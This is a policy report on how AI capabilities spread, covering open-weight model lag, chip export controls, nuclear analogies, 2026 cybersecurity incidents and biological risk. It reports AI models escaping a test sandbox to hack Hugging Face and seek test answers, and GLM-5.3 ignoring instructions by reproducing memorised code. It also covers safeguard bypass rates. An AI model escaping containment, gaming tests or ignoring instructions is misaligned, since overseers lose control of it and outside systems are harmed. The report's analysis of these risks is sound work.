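In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every actor can do more with the same budget, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody had reached before.

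Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost halves every six months. A developer with $100 million can afford it in about 20 months, one with $10 million in about 40 months, and one with $1 million in five years. More people gain the capability even as the leading developer moves beyond it. After 20 months, a developer that still has $1 billion to spend can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

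Whoever spends the most will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and will have some time to warn people and build defences before others develop it too. This lead is useful against threats that a stronger AI can defend against. It helps much less if the capability others later develop is enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, because the leader's newer model doesn't make older ones harmless.

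More efficient training also weakens rules that apply only above a certain amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act uses such a threshold to identify models that need closer scrutiny. If developers can reach the same ability with a thousandth of the computation, a dangerous model may fall well below it. Kembery notes that it's unclear how regulators would gather the evidence to keep adjusting the threshold.

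### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models. It is roughly how long a developer can delay wide access to a capability by keeping a model's weights private.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

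One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to work that needs a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The other tests had models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. The main test has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model of about the same age. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer of them, and because a model that stalls may be bad at hacking or may have lost track of a long plan. The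 networks also had no active defenders.

An open-weight model that catches up with another model can be much cheaper to use. AISI found that a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI cautioned that its results didn't show whether open-weight models would keep up with the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. By September one open-weight model, GLM-5.3, largely had. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model's ability to build working attacks resembles Mythos Preview's.

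In October 2026, Barry compared models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models of October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

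Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a much smaller lag for general ability. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

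These figures differ partly because they measure different skills. Closed models may have a bigger lead over open models in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of only four months on its general index between January and May 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* cites a separate study that put the lag in hacking at 5.7 months.

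AISI and Epoch AI also measured the lag from different dates. AISI counted back from the open-weight model's release, while Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for at least a month. Kimi's figure grew from 64 days to 93 although the model did not change. A lag measured on an ordinary day will nearly always be longer than one measured on release day, and it better reflects what people can download that day.

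The choice of tests probably matters as much. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or its answers can end up in the training data, so public scores may overstate how capable open-weight models are.

None of these measurements shows that the overall lag is shrinking quickly. AISI's figures for the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka compares only public models, and developers may have had the same abilities privately for some time. If so, the lag behind their best work is longer.

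Even so, the lag is shorter than expected from differences in computing power alone. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halved every six months and developers' supply never changed, a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power would be about 17 months behind. If every developer's supply also quadrupled each year, the lag would be about eight months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind at release. National totals are only a rough guide to what one company has, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. But published research and distillation have probably also helped Chinese developers keep up, and those developers have been able to rent chips outside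 China.

### Chips as the remaining chokepoint

The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Nvidia dominates their design, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Kembery quotes an influential description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that governments can find it, deny it to people and count it, which they can't do with an algorithm.

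The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company could get around these restrictions by renting chips in another country's data centre. The Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls announced a rule in November to prevent this (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil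 and Thailand now need licences too, because of the risk that someone will divert the chips, though US-based companies operating there are largely exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, or a smaller number of newer chips. Training a leading model takes many times more, so the rule would cover any serious attempt to train one in a single data centre, or in several that operate as one. But a few hundred chips are enough to run or fine-tune an open-weight model, so the rule does little about people who only want to use models that others have trained.

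The same November rule abolished the export category for model weights. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Trump administration had never enforced it. *The open weight paradox* points out that the category excluded any model whose developer had already "published" it, because US export law generally doesn't cover public information. Even if the category had been enforced, a company would have needed permission to send its weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to release them as open weights for everyone.

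Governments have more power over hosted models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Another analysis in Lawfare casts doubt on whether remote use of a model legally counts as an export. The order still worked immediately because Anthropic held the only copies, and it would have had no effect if the weights had been public.

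It is harder to tell how much the chip controls have achieved. A commentary in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale, because China's gap with the United States narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of the traffic among the top models in 2026. This is decent evidence that the controls didn't stop China from building good models, but they may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be to American ones with unlimited chips. There have also been reports of large-scale smuggling, so the controls have never been as tight in practice as on paper.

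Chip shortages do affect Chinese companies. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), releasing the weights could let K3 spread far beyond Moonshot's own machines, because other companies can run it on theirs. A government that limits a rival's chips may therefore give the rival's companies another reason to release their weights. For anyone mainly worried about individual attackers, the added risk from released weights would outweigh the benefit of the chip limits.

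Export controls can delay the training of stronger models and limit how many copies a company can run at once. Just Security similarly argues that they can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open releases. Intervention on open weights is effective only before they are published, and it requires action by the government of the country where the developer is based. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models, and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions of its own. If China did restrict exports of these models, that would slow the spread of weights more than any American rule on chips could.

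### Is nuclear nonproliferation a useful model?

Several leaders of AI companies have proposed an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited it as an example, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an international agency on that scale. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed deterring rival states by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, also borrows the idea of nonproliferation to keep AI from terrorists.

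The best argument that governments can limit the spread of advanced AI is that nuclear nonproliferation has worked better than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are still only nine. The number stayed low because enriching uranium takes an industrial effort that few countries could make and that others could usually detect. That gave governments something to control, even though uranium ore isn't rare and the basic physics isn't secret. Advanced chips are at least as hard to make, and even fewer companies can make them.

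AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disagrees, describing the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel that works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. It argues that chips don't meet this condition because smugglers move them, Chinese companies have every incentive to learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. AI is also useful for almost everything, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a ban or strict quota on AI would sacrifice far more benefits than one on bomb material.

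The article adds that even a single crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how good it is compared with everyone else's. This is a sensible point about competition between states, but it applies poorly to catastrophes. If a model is capable enough to help a small group start a pandemic, it is dangerous however far ahead the leading models are by then.

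Much of this disagreement goes away if training and copying are treated separately. Governments could plausibly license, inspect or even halt the training of the most powerful models, much as they do with enrichment plants, at least while training needs huge numbers of chips. But inspections can't give them control over a file that a million people have downloaded. The physicist Emilio Segrè remarked that the atomic bomb project would have failed if a few properties of the atom had differed by a factor of two. Kembery uses this remark to argue that strategies for controlling a technology depend on technical facts, which are changing quickly in AI.

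Critics of the nuclear model have proposed alternatives, but most are aimed at governments and companies. Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what countries do with AI than what they have. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and a US–Soviet agreement that restrained dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting the ships themselves. They also suggest sharing safety technology with rivals, as the United States did with the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The AI Frontiers article recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and medicines. These measures could reduce accidents and make war less likely, but a lone attacker with a downloaded model isn't party to the agreements and can ignore the standards.

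### Dynamite and the assault rifle

Technologies that spread to individuals have closer precedents than the nuclear bomb. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and security, traces two of them in *Power to the People* (2020).

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, after finding that an absorbent earth made nitroglycerine safe enough to carry. Miners and railway builders bought it in large quantities. Revolutionaries soon wanted it too, because it let a few people do the kind of damage that had once required an army's artillery. In February 1880, Russian revolutionaries smuggled dynamite into the Winter Palace and killed about a dozen people, but missed the tsar. Radical newspapers and pamphlets printed instructions and praised the bombers, and the attacks spread to many other countries over the following decades.

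The Kalashnikov assault rifle spread differently. The Soviet Union designed it for its own soldiers in the 1940s and gave it to allies and friendly guerrillas, along with permission to manufacture it. The rifle is simple, cheap and hard to break, and common estimates put the number made at up to 100 million.

Cronin argues that the technologies that empower violent individuals tend to be cheap, portable, easy to use and useful for other purposes, and that they are usually somewhat behind the cutting edge. Governments focused on each other's most advanced weapons can easily overlook them. Open-weight models fit this description fairly well, including in being behind the cutting edge. A government that watches only the strongest closed models could miss the ones attackers are most likely to use.

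Governments eventually got some control over dynamite. Britain began licensing explosives factories and stores in 1875, and in 1883, during an Irish republican bombing campaign, Parliament made it much easier to prosecute people caught with explosives they couldn't account for. Such laws can help even after dynamite has spread, because bombers use it up and have to get more. Rifles are harder to control because they last for decades, so a country that closes its factories still has the rifles it already made. An AI model's weights last at least as long, and anyone who has a copy can make more.

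Societies lived through decades of dynamite bombings without collapsing because each attack killed relatively few people. The 1920 Wall Street bombing, among the deadliest of its time, killed nearly forty. If the worst that someone can do with a downloaded model is comparable, policing and better defences may be enough, as they more or less were for dynamite. But an engineered virus that spreads from person to person could kill far more people, so stopping most attacks might not be enough.

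## What has happened in cybersecurity as powerful models have spread?

In early April 2026, an AI model that could carry out sophisticated hacking by itself was available only to its developer, Anthropic, and about fifty organizations it had chosen. By September, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at hacking. Cybersecurity has come closer than any other field to testing both sides of the dispute. The test is messy because attackers, defenders and models were all changing at once, and most of the people who reported the results had a commercial interest in them.

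### A head start for chosen defenders

Anthropic gave defenders gated access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use to break in), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had equally good tools for finding them.

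By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations would join the project.

Finding flaws was much quicker than fixing them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that Anthropic had passed 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects by May 22, and that only 97 of those findings, about 6%, had a confirmed fix. A summary on longform.social puts the figure for the most serious flaws at 75 out of 530. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and these counts leave out whatever the partners fixed in their own products, so the eventual benefit was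 probably much larger.

Sceptics doubted the headline number. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, describes a batch of five findings in which three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. It also points out that Anthropic used Claude to rate how severe the flaws were. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. One of its examples is Aisle, a security firm that says its product beat Mythos in several tests, though it has a commercial interest in that claim.

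Anthropic benefits commercially if its model looks powerful and responsibly handled, which is a reason to discount the 10,000 figure somewhat. Mosk's comparison of American and Chinese software firms is better evidence that early access helped, because it measured how often attackers exploited the flaws rather than how many were found.

Gated access added few capable actors and probably made some attacks more likely to fail. But it gave the model to about 200 organizations, and a hospital or water utility outside the programme benefited only after it received and installed a finished patch. The programme's results also provide very little evidence about catastrophic risk, because nobody knows whether any of the flaws found would have led to a catastrophe or how many equally serious flaws remain.

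### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an autonomous AI agent got in through the system that processes datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The company found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data, but found no sign of tampering with the public models.

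Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They had escaped from an isolated test environment and gone looking for the answers to the tests OpenAI was giving them, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). A speaker in a discussion on the newsletter ChinaTalk said that the incident had lasted many weeks and that the models had also hacked OpenAI's internal infrastructure.

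This counts as an attempt when estimating the yearly rate of catastrophe, even though nobody intended an attack. It came from one of the few companies with the most money and staff to prevent such incidents. The models' weights weren't public, so a ban on open weights would have made no difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests.

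These accidents can support either side. Someone worried about a few powerful companies can reasonably argue that the companies themselves are dangerous. But if the best-resourced developers lose control of their agents several times in one summer, thousands of less careful people running similar agents would presumably lose control more often. The second argument seems somewhat stronger for models of equal ability. However, the models that people can download are weaker than the ones that escaped, and few people who download them can run as many copies at once as OpenAI can.

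The incident became famous for Hugging Face's defence. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on its own machines. The company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without having to send stolen credentials to another company.

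This is the best example of open weights helping a defender. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in telling the story, because its business depends on people sharing models, but it also said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Sherman uses the episode to argue against banning Chinese models from the United States, since a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had failed it.

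The problem could also have been solved without open weights, because a developer can relax its filters for defenders it has already vetted. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had made its specialist security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. Defenders would have to arrange this access before an attack, since applying during one would delay their response. But they would also need to prepare to follow Hugging Face's own advice, which is to choose a capable model that runs on their own machines and check it before they need it. That is realistic for a company with its own chips and AI engineers, but a school district would probably need to hire someone.

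The incident also shows how hard it can be to identify an attacker. When Hugging Face published its account, it still didn't know which model had driven the attack, or whether that model was hosted or downloaded. The public found out because OpenAI investigated and came forward.

### Z.ai releases GLM-5.3

On August 14, Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access, tested the model and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai meant to make the model better at discovering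 flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than the company had intended.

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It published a list of vulnerabilities its models had found and offered to scan other open-source projects for bugs. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the list at 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai also admitted that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. It released the weights after the two weeks.

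Z.ai had a strong financial interest in the launch. Its shares had risen more than 2,000% between their listing in Hong Kong in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention, according to KrASIA, though they fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3. Three days after the announcement, Z.ai's most prominent critic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has interests too, since it sells access to competing models and its own models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, but that doesn't make Brockman wrong.

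Two weeks gives partners time to find flaws, but the low rate of fixes after Glasswing's first six weeks suggests it isn't much time to repair them.

### How capable is GLM-5.3 as an attacker?

Z.ai, Anthropic and a security firm called Irregular all tested how well the model could hack, and each compared it with a closed model.

| What the test measured | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
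| Finding and confirming flaws in source code | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Exploiting well-protected software | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Building attacks within six hours | Z.ai | 130 tasks | 247 tasks (Mythos 5) |
| Building working exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview) |
| Attacks with many stages on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 different scenarios (GPT-6 Astra) |

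In these tests, the model is as good as its closed rivals at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. Irregular's comparison suggests that it is further behind in attacks with many stages, but the two models were tested on different scenarios, so the size of that gap is uncertain. This pattern is mildly encouraging for defenders, who need to find and repair flaws in their own software, whereas an attacker has to exploit a flaw and often do much more afterwards.

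Anthropic's result looks worse for defenders only because it compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the April model, rather than with its stronger successor, Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. If every attempt were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes about half the time by chance.

A success rate of 12% isn't very reassuring either, because an attacker can try again. Ten independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one working exploit 73% of the time, compared with 77% for Mythos Preview. But some flaws are harder to exploit than others, so repeated attempts on one flaw aren't independent, and these figures are probably too high for a difficult target and too low for an easy one.

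Fasano and colleagues, who carried out Anthropic's assessment, also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

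Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and governments see open weights as reckless. It was also evaluating its own safeguards on Claude. But the finding about GLM-5.3 fits that of Irregular, whose testers met no refusals on any attack task. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the refusals out, so even perfect safeguards at release would have delayed skilled attackers only briefly. They might have done more to hinder people who use the model through a website and don't know how to retrain it.

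The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. It called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI has no product to sell, though it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces American export controls against China. Its earlier report, CAISI (2026), found GLM-5.2 comparable to older closed models, much as AISI did. Such comparisons don't measure how likely an attack on a real network, such as a hospital's, is to succeed.

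Irregular, a company whose business is testing the security of AI models, ran a test closer to a real intrusion. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, complete steps that depend on each other, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. One success doesn't show that a model is reliable, but it is a sensible threshold for judging danger, because an attacker can try again after a failure that nobody notices.

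In a separate exercise, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had evidently memorised much of the original code during training, and this helped in about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). In other tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. Closed models have also relied on memorised code.

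Scores for finding flaws in well-known software may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar software. The violations are a separate concern, because an agent that ignores instructions in order to get the right answer might also ignore the limits set by someone using it to test their own network. Something like this happened at Hugging Face.

Test results also go out of date quickly. In July, British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 41 exploit tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. The DeepLearning.AI article takes this as a sign that the alarm about open weights may exceed the threat. But by the time the article reached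 readers, GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4% on Z.ai's version of the same benchmark, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

### How fast can attackers exploit a published fix?

Attackers have long studied published patches to find the flaws they fix, but turning a patch into a working attack used to take a lot of time and expertise.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on the Firefox browser from its security fixes. They work at Epoch AI, which has done paid work for AI developers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in its public code before it ships them to users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what was public on the day of each Firefox release and allowed it up to 48 hours. It built a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack would have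 let the attacker read files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Firefox now ships an update every week, so an attack ready after two days could have worked for about five more days, and for longer against people who delay updates. The model also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release. The fix should make future attacks of this kind harder.

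The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, even though the researchers spent around $100,000 on the attempt. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall. Still, such different results for two browsers with hundreds of millions of users each suggest that good defences could still hold against the most capable open-weight hacking model of the time.

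A real emergency had begun nine days before Epoch AI published these results. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, its maintainers shipped urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after searching the code with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws got out early and many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

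By October 26, attacks had succeeded against servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). So some attackers had a working method no more than five days after the fix. Among defenders, a website with automatic updates might install a fix within hours, while hospitals take 471 days on average, as Song reported.

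Of the year's episodes, this one came closest to threatening society as a whole, because a single method of attack might have worked against a large part of the web. Well-meaning people using hosted AI found the flaws, and a very public alarm got many site owners to act quickly, as the optimists' argument predicts. But defenders also needed to be able to restrict their systems for a few days, which isn't always possible. A broadcaster can do this with its website without endangering anyone, but a hospital can't easily do it with the systems that run its wards. It is also unclear whether attackers failed to exploit the flaws widely because the patches came first or because few of them tried.

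### What have criminals and spies done with AI?

Criminals and spies were using AI to hack well before anyone could download GLM-5.3. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code programming agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. That November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about thirty targets and had broken into a few. The agent did most of the work, but it sometimes invented credentials or reported public information as secret.

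Both cases involved a hosted model, and the public knows about them because Anthropic could read what the attackers had typed. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who has worked on AI at Meta, thinks this visibility had deterred many attackers. In June, he argued that GLM-5.2 had removed this deterrent because an attacker could run it privately on eight data-centre chips (Saxe, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*). He expected a black market to grow up around such models, like those for stolen passwords and malicious software.

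Saxe proposed getting the best models to defenders everywhere, even if some attackers would also reach them through hosted access. A commentary in Lawfare similarly calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on making computer systems more secure. Both proposals accept that the number of capable actors will rise and are meant to lower the share of attacks that succeed.

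So far, there is more evidence of attackers experimenting with AI than of attackers succeeding on a new scale. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the AI-built exploits used in real attacks weren't very good, and that criminals were more eager to use the technology than skilled at using it. In August, the security company Dream said attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Dream sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to publicise them.

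Nathan Lambert made the sceptics' case in an October essay, *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (2026), pointing out that no serious public attack had followed the warnings. Lambert has a professional and financial stake in the subject, having trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI and selling subscriptions to a newsletter about AI. According to a summary on 4o4-ai.pages.dev, Lambert argued in an earlier essay that critics wrongly assume that downloading a model's weights is enough to reproduce what it can do, when attackers also need computing power and the software around the model. Lambert still worried in *Lessons from the hacks* (2026), written after the summer's break-ins, that neither fast-growing AI companies nor the federal government had incentives suited to such rapid change.

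Epoch AI's experiment partly supports Lambert's point about tools. The researchers spent more than $100,000, much of it on building a realistic test environment and on preliminary trials, before they could attack Firefox for $1,000 per attack. Most criminals would struggle to do that work, but it only has to be done once. If somebody sells or leaks the finished tools, as has often happened with other hacking tools, later attackers pay only the $1,000. This obstacle probably delays the spread of the capability by months rather than preventing it.

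The absence of a publicly known serious attack is evidence against the most alarming predictions. If GLM-5.3 had let thousands of people cripple large companies at will, and many of them had wanted to, somebody would probably have noticed by October. The absence is weaker evidence about rarer attacks, because the weights had been public for only about two months. If the model caused one very serious attack a year on average, there would still be an 85% chance of seeing none in that time. At five a year, the chance would be 43%. Victims also keep quiet about many attacks, and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model.

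No public report since the release has traced a mass attack to GLM-5.3, although the PHP flaws looked like an ideal opportunity for one. This supports Lambert's view. But most criminal hackers want money, so they have a reason to leave their victims able to pay. We can learn little from their behaviour about the much smaller number of people who would use the same tools to shut down a power grid and try to keep it down.

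## Does wide access let more people carry out biological attacks?

If wide access to AI is dangerous in any field, it is probably dangerous in biology. A contagious virus spreads without further help from the person who released it, so one successful attack could be enough for a catastrophe. Someone who shuts down a power grid, by contrast, has to stop engineers from restoring it. Defenders are also slower than in cybersecurity, because a vaccine against a new virus has taken most of a year at best. The attackers may be few and indifferent to punishment, so threats would do little to stop them.

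Good evidence is scarce because nobody can safely test whether a novice with AI could start a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues note that even studying how AI helps with weapons development could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons. Researchers therefore measure how well people do similar but harmless laboratory tasks, or answer questions and write plans.

### What has kept biological attacks rare

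An attacker has to get through several stages, and AI is likely to help with some more than others.

| Stage | Why it is hard | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The relevant science is scattered and technical | Finding it, explaining it and fitting it together |
| Materials | Some are regulated, and suppliers check customers | Advice, but not the materials themselves |
| Hands-on skill | Experiments fail for reasons that manuals leave out | Help with working out what went wrong |
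| Testing | It is hard to know whether a product would work as intended | Predictions, which still need experiments to confirm them |
| Release | Conditions outside a laboratory are unpredictable, and the attacker may be caught | Help with planning |

The chances of success at each stage multiply. A novice with a 30% chance of getting through each of the five stages would have about a 0.24% chance of completing them all. If AI doubled the chance at three stages, the total would rise to about 2%, eight times as high. But if the novice has practically no chance at some stage where AI doesn't help, help with the others makes little difference to the total.

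Two attacks with anthrax, a deadly disease that rarely spreads between people, suggest how much expertise has mattered. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and members with scientific training. Yet when it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill, because it used a harmless strain from animal vaccines. In 2001, anthrax sent through the post killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Among other things, the cult lacked expert advice, which is what a chatbot can most easily supply.

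### Answering questions and writing plans

In early 2024, OpenAI and the research organization RAND each tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. RAND found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only the internet. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are out of date because the models they tested are about three years old.

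Models improved quickly after that. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, covers problems that arise in real experiments. Test-takers get credit for a question only if they pick every correct statement from a list. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, better than 94% of the experts. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, points out that these scores left open whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

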